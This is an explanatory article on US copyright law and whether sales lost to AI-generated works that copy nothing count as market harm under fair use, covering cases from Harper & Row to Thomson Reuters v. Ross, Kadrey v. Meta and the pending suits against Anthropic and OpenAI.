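# Market substitution as a harm when AI systems produce unlimited competing works

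## How copyright measures the harm done by a copy

Market substitution, in copyright law, is the loss that an author or publisher suffers when buyers take something else in place of the original work. American courts treat it as the central harm that copyright exists to prevent. For most of copyright's history, the substitute was a copy, such as a pirated edition, a bootleg recording, or a magazine article that revealed the best pages of a book before it came out. A company can now train an AI system on millions of novels, songs or photographs, and the system can then produce new ones in any quantity. Most of these don't closely resemble any single original, but they may still take readers, listeners and commissions from the people who made the originals. Lawyers and economists disagree about whether the law should count that loss as a harm, and they start from the rules that judges developed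 for copies.

### What copyright protects

American copyright gives the author of an original work the exclusive right to reproduce it, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public, in most cases until seventy years after the author's death. These rights cover expression, such as the particular words of a novel or notes of a song. Anyone may use ideas, facts, methods, styles and genres. If a novelist publishes a romance set in Regency England, copyright protects her sentences and the detailed working-out of her plot, but other writers may still use the setting or tell a story about a proud man and a clever woman who dislike each other until the last chapter. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Bibas (2025) gave the damsel in distress of historical romance as an example of a stock element, which follows from the nature of the work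 and which no author can claim.

A copyright owner who sues for infringement must prove that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. A writer who reads two hundred romances and then writes her own usually doesn't infringe their copyrights, even if she learned a lot from them.

Even proven copying is sometimes lawful. Fair use is the American rule that excuses some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors, which Congress wrote into the Copyright Act:

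1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copied work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the copied work, or on its value.

The defendant must prove fair use or be liable for infringement. A fair use requires no permission or payment. The first and fourth fair use factors usually decide the case. Under the first, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from the original's. Under the fourth, they ask about market harm, and must separate the losses the law counts, which lawyers call cognizable, from those that are real but have no remedy.

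### Training copies and outputs

A generator is an AI system that produces new text, images or music after training on existing works. To build one that writes prose, a developer downloads, scans or buys a large library of text and stores the copies. Software splits the text into short units and converts them into numbers. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers that takes in a stretch of text and predicts the next unit. A training program compares the prediction with what the author wrote and adjusts the model's numbers slightly so that a similar prediction would be closer next time. The program repeats this an enormous number of times across the whole library. After training, the developer can run the model without the library. When a user types a request, the model composes a new text, called an output, one unit at a time.

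Copyright applies differently to training and to outputs. Training makes complete, literal copies of works, and making them without permission infringes the right of reproduction unless fair use excuses it. An output infringes only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression of a particular work. Models sometimes memorise passages and reproduce them, and a court can treat a reproduced chapter like any other copy. But the copying takes place in training, which the public never sees, while the competition comes from outputs that mostly copy nothing a court would recognise.

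### Four ways to lose the same sales

Suppose the Regency novelist's book normally sells 20,000 copies a year but sells 18,000 one year. Four different events could explain the 2,000-copy drop.

In each of four hypothetical cases, a novelist loses 2,000 sales of her Regency romance. In the first, a website offers a pirated copy, and 2,000 readers download it instead of paying. In the second, a humorist publishes a parody that borrows the novel's opening, its heroine and some of its sentences, and 2,000 people who would have bought the original don't, because they can no longer take it seriously. In the third, a rival publishes a better Regency romance, and 2,000 readers choose that instead. In the fourth, a company trains a generator on the novel and many other books, then uses it to publish 10,000 Regency romances, none of which is substantially similar to hers. Together they draw away 2,000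 of her readers, or one lost sale for every five novels.

The loss to the author is identical throughout. The traditional test treats it as follows.

| Event | Copying of protected expression | Do the 2,000 lost sales count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pirated copy | All of it | Yes |
| Parody | Part of it | No, where the mockery put readers off; yes, where they took the parody as a replacement |
| Rival's novel | None | No. Without infringement, a court never gets to fair use |
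| Generator's 10,000 novels | The whole book in training, little or nothing in the outputs | Not as direct substitution, although a court does have to apply the fourth factor |

The last row is the difficult one. Each of the 10,000 novels, considered alone, is like the rival's novel, and the rival is free to compete. But the rival copied nothing, so nobody asks a judge to measure her effect on the market. The company did copy, in training, so a judge must ask how its use affected the market for the original, and decide whether to count sales lost to books that appear lawful.

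Direct substitution occurs when a buyer takes a copy or close imitation of a work instead of the work itself, as a pirate's customers do. Indirect substitution occurs when a buyer instead takes a different, non-infringing work that serves the same want. Market dilution is the recent theory that many indirect substitutes, made possible by copying for training, amount to harm under the fourth factor. The older decisions of the Supreme Court and the appeals courts almost entirely concern direct substitution.

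### Direct substitution in the leading cases

Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises (1985) concerned President Gerald Ford's memoir. *The Nation*, a political magazine, obtained the manuscript before publication and ran an article that quoted about 300 words of it, including the passages on Ford's pardon of Richard Nixon. *Time* had agreed to pay $25,000 to print the first excerpts, but it cancelled after the article appeared and withheld the second half of the fee. The Supreme Court rejected *The Nation*'s fair use defence. Few later plaintiffs have been able to link a copy so directly to a lost payment.

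The justices added a rule that reaches well beyond those facts. An owner need not show that the defendant's own copying did serious damage, only that the conduct would hurt the potential market for the work if it "should become widespread". One reader who photocopies the Regency novel costs its author next to nothing, but a practice of photocopying novels could cost her most of her income, and the judge must consider the effect of the practice. To apply the rule to a generator, the judge must therefore define the practice. One candidate is every developer training on every novel without payment, which is far broader than one company's use of one book. Defining the practice this broadly still does not settle which of its consequences count.

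In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music (1994), the Supreme Court distinguished two ways a parody can reduce sales of the original. The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a crude version of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher refused permission. The Court held unanimously that a commercial parody can be fair use. A parody may, like a harsh theatre review, persuade the public that the original is ridiculous. Those lost sales don't count as copyright harm, even if they destroy the whole market for the original, because criticism "suppresses demand" while infringement "usurps" it. A copyright owner can complain only when the public gets from the defendant what it would otherwise have bought from the owner. The Court sent the case back because the record had no evidence on whether the recording had harmed the market for an ordinary, non-mocking rap version of the song, which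 the publisher might have wanted to license.

Whether copyright law recognizes a loss therefore depends on how the loss comes about, not on its size, which helps the parodist. Campbell's implications for the rival and the generator are less clear, because their readers have not turned against the Regency novel. They wanted a romance and got one elsewhere. This is closer to usurping demand for the novel than to suppressing it through criticism, but what they got contained none of the author's expression.

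The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, came closer to that situation in Authors Guild v. Google (2015). Google had scanned more than 20 million books, most of them without permission, to build a search engine that showed users which books contained a phrase, along with a few "snippets" of about an eighth of a page each. Judge Pierre Leval accepted that the scans were complete copies and that authors would lose some sales because of the snippets, but he still found fair use. The search tool helped people learn about books without giving them a usable replacement for one, since Google had blocked parts of every book from view and users could not reassemble the text even through repeated searches.

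Leval illustrated the lost sales with a student who needs to know the year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. The student finds 1921 in a snippet from a biography and no longer has any reason to buy or borrow the book. The biographer has lost a reader to a product that copying made possible. Leval did not count this loss because the student took a historical fact, which copyright does not protect. If this reasoning extends to genre, it goes against the Regency novelist in the fourth case, because her lost readers wanted a kind of story, which she never owned. But Leval was writing about scraps of information that occasionally satisfy a researcher, and his case did not involve a machine that produced whole biographies.

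*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) changed how courts assess the purpose of a copy. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could use her portrait of the musician Prince as the reference for one illustration. Warhol made a whole series from it. After Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put another image from the series on a cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The Supreme Court considered only the 2016 licence and found that both pictures served the same purpose there, as portraits of Prince for a magazine to run with a story about him. When a use shares the original's purpose and is commercial, the first fair use factor will normally count against the defendant unless there is some further justification for the copying.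 The Court expressed no view on whether Warhol could lawfully have made the series or hung it in a museum.

After Warhol, a judge has to assess the purpose of each use separately, and a defendant who copied once may have several uses to defend. A company that trains a model on the Regency novel could use the model to catch plagiarists, to help scholars trace how dialogue changed over the decades, or to sell Regency romances. The training copies would be the same, but the third use is much closer than the other two to the novelist's own, and closer to being a substitute. The justices tied the first factor to the problem of substitution, so the two factors that matter most now tend to favor the same side.

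### Lost licence fees

An author can lose licensing fees as well as sales to readers. Someone who copies a work without permission avoids paying for a license, and courts have long been willing to treat the missing fee as market harm in its own right. *Time*'s cancelled payment was a loss of this sort, as was the fee that Goldsmith never received. In the fourth running case, the loss would be whatever the company should have paid to train on the novel. That amount is separate from the 2,000 lost sales. If the novelist has a right to it, she has that right even if the generator never produces a romance, or produces 10,000 that nobody reads.

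Counting an unpaid licence fee as harm is circular. The author has lost a fee only if the copier needed her permission, and the court is weighing the fair use factors to decide whether the copier did. If every unpaid fee counted, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case, including those against parodists, because an owner can always say that she would have accepted money.

Courts have tried to limit the circularity of the argument from lost licence fees by restricting which markets count. In Campbell, the Supreme Court counted only markets that creators "would in general develop or license others to develop". It excluded the market for works that mock the original, because authors rarely license them. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), an oil company's scientist had photocopied journal articles for his files. The Second Circuit majority agreed that the fee argument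 can be circular and confined it to markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The market for photocopying licences qualified because publishers had by then set up a clearing house to sell them. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the reasoning was still circular because companies would buy such licences only if courts first told them that they had to.

His objection has some force for AI. Developers have bought licences to train on news archives and book lists, and owners cite the deals as proof of a working market. But a developer might also sign such a deal as insurance against a lawsuit, in which case it mainly shows that the law is uncertain. Defendants less often mention that the reasoning can also be circular in their favour. A judge might find no harm because no market for training licences exists, when that market may have failed to form because developers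 assumed they could copy for free. In June 2025, two federal judges in California declined to count lost training fees in Kadrey v. Meta and Bartz v. Anthropic, both brought by authors whose books were used to train models. A judge in Delaware had reached the opposite conclusion four months earlier.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The Delaware case is about legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a subscription database of court decisions. Nobody owns the decisions, but Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a decision, which appear above the text and link to the passages they summarise. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions. It asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

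Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from court decisions, which the drafters graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross used the memos to train its program to match questions with passages that answer them. A lawyer using the finished product typed in a question and got back extracts from a database of some ten million court decisions, but no headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed its platform the next year, blaming the cost of the litigation, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

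Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as the trial judge, had decided in 2023 that a jury should settle most of the dispute. On 11 February 2025 he reversed himself. After comparing 2,830 headnotes one by one with the matching memo questions, he held that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them and that fair use did not excuse it. He gave the second factor to Ross because headnotes involve less creativity than a novel. He also gave Ross the third factor, because it depends on how much of the work reaches the public as a possible competing substitute, and no headnotes reached the public. He gave the first factor to Thomson Reuters because Ross had used the headnotes commercially, to make it easier to build a rival research tool.

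On the fourth factor, the judge found harm in two markets. One was the market for legal research platforms, where Ross "meant to compete with Westlaw by developing a market substitute". The other was a potential market in data for training legal AI. The judge held that it didn't matter whether Thomson Reuters had ever sold or used its headnotes for that purpose. An effect on the potential market was "enough", and Ross, which carried the burden of proof, had not shown that no such market existed. The circularity objection is easy to see here because Thomson Reuters had turned down the one licence fee that Ross offered to negotiate. Its best reply is that a right to charge includes a right to refuse, and that the Harper & Row rule requires the judge to consider the effect of every developer taking headnotes without permission, including those to whom Thomson Reuters would gladly have sold.

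The finding about platforms is more interesting for generators because it doesn't fit well with the idea of direct substitution. A law firm that dropped Westlaw for Ross got a different product, made up of text that anyone may reproduce, rather than a copy of the headnotes. The case for Ross was that a search engine cannot replace headnotes it never displays, and that competing with Westlaw is legitimate. One can answer that the copied work was Westlaw as a whole, a compilation in which Thomson Reuters holds copyright, and that Ross set out to replace it. That answer works only if the relevant market is the one for the service, with the headnotes as a component. On a narrower view of the market, the judge counted something very like indirect substitution, in the same opinion where he held for Ross on the third factor because the public saw no headnotes.

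Soon after the ruling, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) objected in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that the judge had repeated, without qualification, Harper & Row's description of the fourth factor as the most important, although the Supreme Court in Campbell had told courts to weigh all four factors together. He also found little explanation of why Ross's copying differed from the intermediate copying that courts had excused in Google Books and in earlier cases about plagiarism detection and library search. The judge came closest to explaining this by observing that Ross retrieved court decisions in response to questions, much as Westlaw does.

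### The appeal

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, heard argument in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence on 11 June 2026. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that the dispute differed from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI because Ross's system was not generative, the copied summaries were relatively uncreative, and the two products competed more directly. Ross relied heavily on ASTM v. UpCodes, which the same court had decided in April. The judges in that case thought a website was probably making fair use of technical standards when it republished them verbatim after lawmakers had incorporated them into building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that this result depended on the standards body's failure to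 prove that the website had usurped its market, and that Thomson Reuters had more concrete evidence. Ross's lawyers also conceded at the hearing that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user.

The court affirmed on 29 September 2026, in the first ruling by an American appeals court on copyright and AI training. Writing for the panel in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. The evidence of competition was unusually clear. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and set its prices in line with Westlaw's. Its executives hoped that customers would treat it as a substitute, and some law firms did switch.

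*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the panel's reasoning factor by factor. The judges accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use from showing headnotes to lawyers, but they focused on the final aim, which for both companies was to help researchers find relevant law. They therefore considered the use "minimally transformative, at best". They distinguished Google Books because Google's tool could send readers towards the books, whereas Ross wanted to keep Westlaw's customers for itself. Ross also didn't need the headnotes, because it could have written its questions from millions of free decisions: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The panel disagreed with the trial judge on the third factor. It asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed and held that it had, even though the disputed headnotes made up less than 0.1%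 of Westlaw's 28 million.

The fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because, in Brinsa's account, Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. This is the trial judge's first ground, and it avoids the circularity problem because a lost subscription is a loss whether or not anyone had a right to charge for training. It also means a defendant can cause harm under the fourth factor with a product that contains none of the copied expression, at least where the product is meant for the same customers and purpose as the work it drew on.

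The panel took care to limit the setting to non-generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's AI "would not create any new expression" and could only return passages that judges had already written. Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* reports that Thomson Reuters had also said in its brief that "This is not a generative AI case" and accepted that copying for AI might be fair in other circumstances. The distinction matters under the first factor, because Ross could not argue, as a company whose system writes new novels can, that it copied to produce new expression, the kind of purpose that courts have favoured since Campbell.

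Commentators already dispute how far the court's reasoning extends. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, states his view in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use. The panel looked past the training stage to the final aim of the copying, which would seem to help the Regency novelist, since her book and the generator's 10,000 all exist to give readers a romance. The panel's finding on the market helps her less, because Ross had copied from one product to replace it, and Thomson Reuters could point to law firms that had cancelled its subscription and taken out Ross's. The company with the generator copied from many novelists, and its books compete with all of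 theirs, as well as with every Regency romance it never copied.

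## The market dilution argument

The market dilution theory is an attempt to make that scattered loss count. Its supporters start from the one thing that separates the generator's owner from an ordinary rival novelist, which is that the company copied books to build its product. They reason in five steps:

1. Under the fourth factor, a judge considers the effect of the defendant's use on the potential market for the copied work.
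2. The use is copying for training.
3. That copying lets the generator produce rival works at scale.
4. A sale that an author loses to a non-infringing rival work is still a lost sale.
5. The loss therefore counts against fair use.

In the Regency example, a judge deciding whether the copying was fair should therefore count the 2,000 lost sales. They count even if none of the 10,000 books infringes, because on this theory the use is the copying done in training and the books are its effects.

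The conclusion is only that the loss weighs against the company. A judge would still have to consider the size of the loss and the other three factors. Step 3 is a factual claim that depends on how much the copyrighted books contributed to the generator. Most opponents of the theory attack step 4, which is a legal claim, arguing that copyright has never protected anyone from lawful competition.

### The Copyright Office report

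The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, endorsed the theory in May 2025 in a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. Its opinions don't bind the courts. The Office had asked for public comments, and commenters disagreed about which market a judge should consider. The Copyright Alliance argued that a generator often harms a creator's whole body of work, or the market more broadly, without replacing any single title. Meta argued that copyright law doesn't punish a copier merely for entering the market for works of the same type. Authors Alliance could think of no fair use case in which a court had measured harm so broadly, and the AI company Scenario warned that such a test could amount to a ban on the technology.

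The Office sided with the owners, although it conceded that "this is uncharted territory". It pointed out that Congress had written of the "effect" on the potential market without limiting the word to the effect of copies. Most of its argument, though, concerned the speed and scale at which AI systems generate works. The Office expected that if thousands of AI-generated romances went on sale, the human-written romances in the training data would sell fewer copies, both because more books would compete for each reader and because any particular book would be harder to find. The Regency novelist could then lose a reader who would have preferred her book but never saw it.

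Music streaming services divide a pool of money among the songs that people play, and the Office thought that AI-generated songs would dilute these payments too. It cited a man whom prosecutors had accused of collecting more than $10 million in royalties by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. The case illustrates how extra tracks can take money from a shared pool, but it is poor evidence of substitution because the streams were allegedly fake, so listeners may not have chosen AI-generated songs over songs made by people.

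The Copyright Office also extended the theory to style. Copyright doesn't protect a style as such, but the Office thought that imitations made possible by training could still harm the market for the imitated creator's work. It cited the Writers Guild of America's fear that screenwriters would have to compete with scripts written in their own style, and the many pictures that users had recently generated in the style of a Japanese animation studio. Yet the Office had said earlier that a loss counts only if it arises from an interest that copyright protects, and that the lost sales in the Google Books case did not. Its discussion of dilution doesn't explain why lost demand for an unprotected style would meet that requirement.

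### Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California developed the theory at greater length in his 25 June 2025 ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, found the negotiations harder than expected, and then downloaded the books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer free copies whether or not a work is in copyright. Nobody disputed that Meta had copied the books. Both sides asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

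Chhabria considered three ways in which the copying might have hurt the authors. Llama might have reproduced their books, but neither side's expert showed it producing more than 50 words from any of them. The authors might have lost fees for training licences, a claim he rejected as circular. The third was market dilution, which he found "far more promising".

Chhabria started from the Supreme Court's statement in Campbell that the only relevant harm is market substitution, and replied that "indirect substitution is still substitution". A romance novel written by a language model substitutes for one written by a person when a reader buys it instead. The parody in Campbell was different, because a parody that puts people off a song doesn't replace it. Chhabria also appealed to the purpose of copyright, which he took to be preserving people's incentive to create. An author who loses half her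 sales to non-infringing books has as much reason to stop writing as one who loses half to pirates.

Meta argued that competition from non-infringing works is legitimate. It relied on decisions that had excused video game companies for copying a console maker's code to build compatible products. Chhabria distinguished those decisions because the companies had wanted only the functional parts of the code, and their products had not benefited from any creative expression in it. A language model learns from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how writers express themselves, and it writes better books as a result. If training on copyrighted novels did not improve a generator's romances, he would have no reason to treat them differently from the compatible games.

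### Why scale changed the analysis

Meta argued that the court should not decide the case on this ground because no court had ever decided a fair use case that way. Chhabria attributed the lack of precedent to scale. A court usually compares an original with a single later work. If that work is similar but not similar enough to infringe, it may take a few sales from the original, and the law can allow a little competition. Even if the practice became widespread, somebody would still have to write each competing book. He found the cases on digital tools no more helpful, because a tool such as Google Books could at most show users part or all of the original works. A language model can generate "literally millions of secondary works" in a tiny fraction of the time that people spent writing the books it was trained on.

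Two days earlier, in Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which could also lead to an explosion of competing works. Alsup thought copyright was not concerned with such competition. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because using books to teach a class doesn't enable one person to produce countless competing works with almost no effort.

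In Chhabria's reading, indirect substitution always counted under the fourth factor but was too small to affect a result. Meta and the law professors who supported it read the same history as evidence that such losses don't count at all. Past cases offer limited help in choosing between these readings because none of them involved a copier that had built a system capable of writing. Chhabria's reading is also hard to apply, because he didn't say how many competing works or lost sales would turn tolerable competition into serious harm.

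He expected the answer to depend on the purpose of the training. He found it hard to imagine fair use for a tool that could earn its maker billions or trillions of dollars while enabling an endless stream of competing books. Meta had forecast revenue of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion from generative AI over ten years. Training for a nonprofit purpose such as medical research might be fair despite some dilution. He also dismissed the warning that a ruling for authors would halt the technology, because a developer that loses a fair use defence can usually continue by paying for a licence.

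### Which works are most exposed

Chhabria thought the danger generators pose to authors was greatest where readers want something many writers could supply, and smallest where they want a particular author.

| Kind of work | Expected effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | Large | Readers mainly want a clear and accurate account of an event |
| Images | Large | A model can supply high-quality pictures at will |
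| Practical guides, such as gardening books | Possibly large | A model can produce books on the same topic |
| Typical romance and spy novels | Possibly large | Similar AI-generated novels could proliferate |
| Lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson | Some | They lack the standing of Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate* |
| Memoirs | Unclear | People read them because of who wrote them |
| Agatha Christie, *The Catcher in the Rye* | Small | Readers look for that author or that book |

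Chhabria offered no sales figures to support these predictions. They are also in tension with the second factor, which gives factual works less protection than creative ones, so a newspaper would start with a weaker claim than a novelist on that factor and a stronger one on the fourth. He added that he was not suggesting that news deserved less protection or that developers should feel freer to train on it.

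The Regency novelist is among the more exposed writers, particularly if she is little known. Chhabria worried less about Christie than about "the next Agatha Christie", who might never get noticed or sell enough to keep writing. Such a writer can sue if she has published books and a company has trained on them. But if the volume of AI-generated mysteries discourages her before she publishes anything, she has no copied work to sue over, even though she has lost the incentive to write, as Chhabria feared.

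### Why Meta still won

The thirteen authors had barely argued market dilution. They did not mention it in their complaint or in their motion for summary judgment. When Meta pointed out that they had no evidence of lost sales, they mostly replied that sales were irrelevant because they were relying on reproduced text and lost licence fees. They referred in passing to one expert's report, which briefly discussed indirect substitution and cited articles about AI-generated books flooding Amazon.

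Meta's expert compared sales before and after the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 and found no discernible short-term effect on the plaintiffs' books or on other books in the training data. This is limited support for the view that generators do no harm, because it covers one model and a brief period, and most of the plaintiffs were well-known writers, the group Chhabria expected to suffer least. However, the plaintiffs offered no measurements of their own in response.

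Meta bore the burden of proof, but the authors still lost. Chhabria acknowledged that Meta had not conclusively shown that its copying could never harm the authors' sales. However, once a defendant presents evidence that there is no harm and the plaintiff presents none to the contrary, the fourth factor favors the defendant. Because Chhabria considered Meta's use highly transformative, the authors needed to win decisively on market harm to win overall.

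The plaintiffs asked Chhabria to infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had done in Hachette v. Internet Archive (2024). There, a website let people download complete copies of the publishers' books for free, and the court needed to infer only that some readers would take a free copy instead of paying. Chhabria said he would have to assume more than that here. He would have to assume that Llama could write competing books, that people would use it to do so, that readers would buy those books instead of books by human authors, that these plaintiffs in particular would lose sales, and that training on copyrighted material had made Llama meaningfully better at writing such books. He thought the harm was possible, "even likely", but he would not presume it.

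Meta therefore won, though Chhabria admitted that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality". The ruling covers only the thirteen plaintiffs because the court had not certified a class of authors. Chhabria wrote that in similar cases market dilution "will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win the fourth factor". He ruled against these plaintiffs, so his decision did not depend on that remark, and other judges may disregard it.

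### What the next plaintiff has to prove

Chhabria set out the questions that the authors' evidence had left open:

1. Can the defendant's own model generate competing books, or will it be able to soon? A developer could configure a model so that it doesn't produce anything of book length, so evidence about some other company's model isn't enough.
2. What are the AI-generated books, and do they compete with the plaintiff's? A flood of cheap thrillers on Amazon may do nothing to a study of domestic violence.
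3. How do they affect sales? They might drown a book out, or take only a few sales at the margin, and the effect might grow as models improve.
4. How does the threat compare with the one the author would face if developers could not copy books like hers?

A plaintiff can answer the first question by testing the model. The second and third require evidence about particular markets, such as what people bought before and after the AI-generated books appeared and whether the buyers had any interest in the plaintiff's kind of work. The comparison with a world without copying is even harder, because nobody can observe that world.

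The Regency novelist would have one advantage over the plaintiffs in Kadrey, since the 10,000 books on sale are in her genre. She would still need to show that those books caused her to lose 2,000 readers, and that the company's generator would have written worse romances, or fewer of them, without training on copyrighted novels. One author with modest sales could hardly pay for a study to show this, but large publishers can, and they have argued dilution in two of the main cases now before American courts.

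### Concord v. Anthropic

Three groups of music publishers, Universal, Concord and ABKCO, are suing Anthropic over the lyrics to 499 songs. Judge Eumi Lee is hearing the case in the same federal district as Chhabria and Alsup, but their opinions don't bind her. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers quote Chhabria and the Copyright Office, and argue that Anthropic trained its Claude models to produce "new" lyrics that dilute the market for their own.

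The publishers give the example of an advertiser who needs words for a jingle and could ask Claude for them instead of paying a songwriter whose lyrics Anthropic used in training. The songwriter would lose the commission even if Claude's lyrics didn't copy an existing song. The publishers present this as something an advertiser could do and don't identify one who did.

Their account of streaming is more precise. A service such as Spotify pays rights holders from a fixed pool in proportion to their share of all streams. Suppose the pool is $500,000 and one publisher's songs account for 1 million of 100 million streams. The publisher receives 1% of the pool, or $5,000. If AI-generated songs add another 10 million streams and the pool stays the same size, the publisher receives 1/110 of it, or about $4,545, which is about 9% less even though people played its songs as often as before. It would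 lose more if some of those people also switched to the AI-generated songs.

In a royalty pool, extra works can thus reduce an owner's income even when they replace none of the owner's plays. This makes dilution easier to demonstrate for music than for novels, because a bookshop doesn't cut the price it pays for one romance when it sells another. However, the calculation assumes that the new songs bring in no new subscribers or advertising. It also doesn't show how many of them used words from Claude, which the publishers would need to know to attribute a share of the loss to Anthropic.

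The publishers add that the flood of new music will crowd out emerging songwriters, and they cite interviews that Anthropic collected using Claude. Creative professionals who use the model spoke of "streaming platform saturation" and of an artistic economy that collapses under automation. The interviews are awkward for Anthropic because they come from its own research and users. As evidence of market harm, they record what creative workers fear rather than income they have lost.

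Concord Music Group and the other publishers have a second argument that the plaintiffs in Kadrey lacked. They say that Claude reproduced their lyrics on request, competing with websites and apps that pay to display them. If Lee accepts that, she could find market harm by direct substitution without deciding whether dilution counts. Anthropic filed its own motion in April. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), it argues that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, are responsible for any lyrics in outputs.

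At argument on 21 October 2026, Lee appeared open to Anthropic's defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. The categories matter because a reproduced lyric is a direct substitute, an original one is at most an indirect substitute, and a mash-up could be either, depending on how much it copies.

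Judge Lee had not ruled by 24 October, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Music publishers have also sued Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 other songs. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a California judge has since dismissed those claims but allowed the publishers to amend them. The dismissal does not resolve the dispute over the 499 songs.

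### In re OpenAI

The larger test is in Manhattan, where Judge Sidney Stein is overseeing about a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs include *The New York Times*, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Authors Guild, and novelists such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If Chhabria's predictions are right, the dilution argument should help the newspapers more than it helps Martin, whose readers want a book by him.

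In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations outside the case. He had not yet ruled on 11 November, when Hendrix (2026) described the dispute in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Kang (2026) counts 29 briefs for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither side in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. At least 44 of the 56 discuss market dilution, and only the market for training licences drew more comment. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which filed a brief against the market dilution theory.

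The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI copied their work without a licence to make products that compete with it. According to Kang, a group of entertainment unions supporting them quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that the better the company's models became, the more genre novelists would fear that OpenAI was taking their place on Amazon. The remark helps with two of the questions that defeated the plaintiffs in Kadrey, because someone inside the company expected its models to write competing books and named the market they would enter. But it was a forecast, and a plaintiff would still need sales data to show that it had come true. The Association of American Publishers likewise warned of future harm, saying that its members risk losing revenue and visibility to a flood of AI-generated books.

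OpenAI has quoted 20 of the briefs in its own support, including one from the US government, and Rijo notes that several of the briefs attack the dilution theory itself. Chhabria took the phrase "indirect" substitution from a 2024 article in which the law professor Matthew Sag, an opponent of the theory, argued that such losses should not count. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), Sag maintains that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative, collective harms, but he allows that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances.

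Stein need not defer to Kadrey, but he must follow the Second Circuit, whose decisions give each side some support. The plaintiffs can cite Hachette, in which the judges held that copyright owners need not produce their own empirical data and inferred an obvious harm over the objections of the defendant's experts. The harm was obvious there because readers could download the whole book. OpenAI and Microsoft can cite Google Books and argue that what Leval said about the student's single fact applies equally to a genre.

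## Whether competition from works that copy nothing can count as harm

The dilution theory works only if copyright law counts a sale lost to a non-infringing book as a harm. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about that, and the Copyright Office and the Justice Department now disagree too. Three weeks after Chhabria's ruling, the law professor Edward Lee (2025) told a Senate committee that he thought its passage on dilution was wrong. Among writers' organisations, the Authors Guild wants courts to count market saturation as a harm, while Authors Alliance opposes the idea.

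### Protection from rivals

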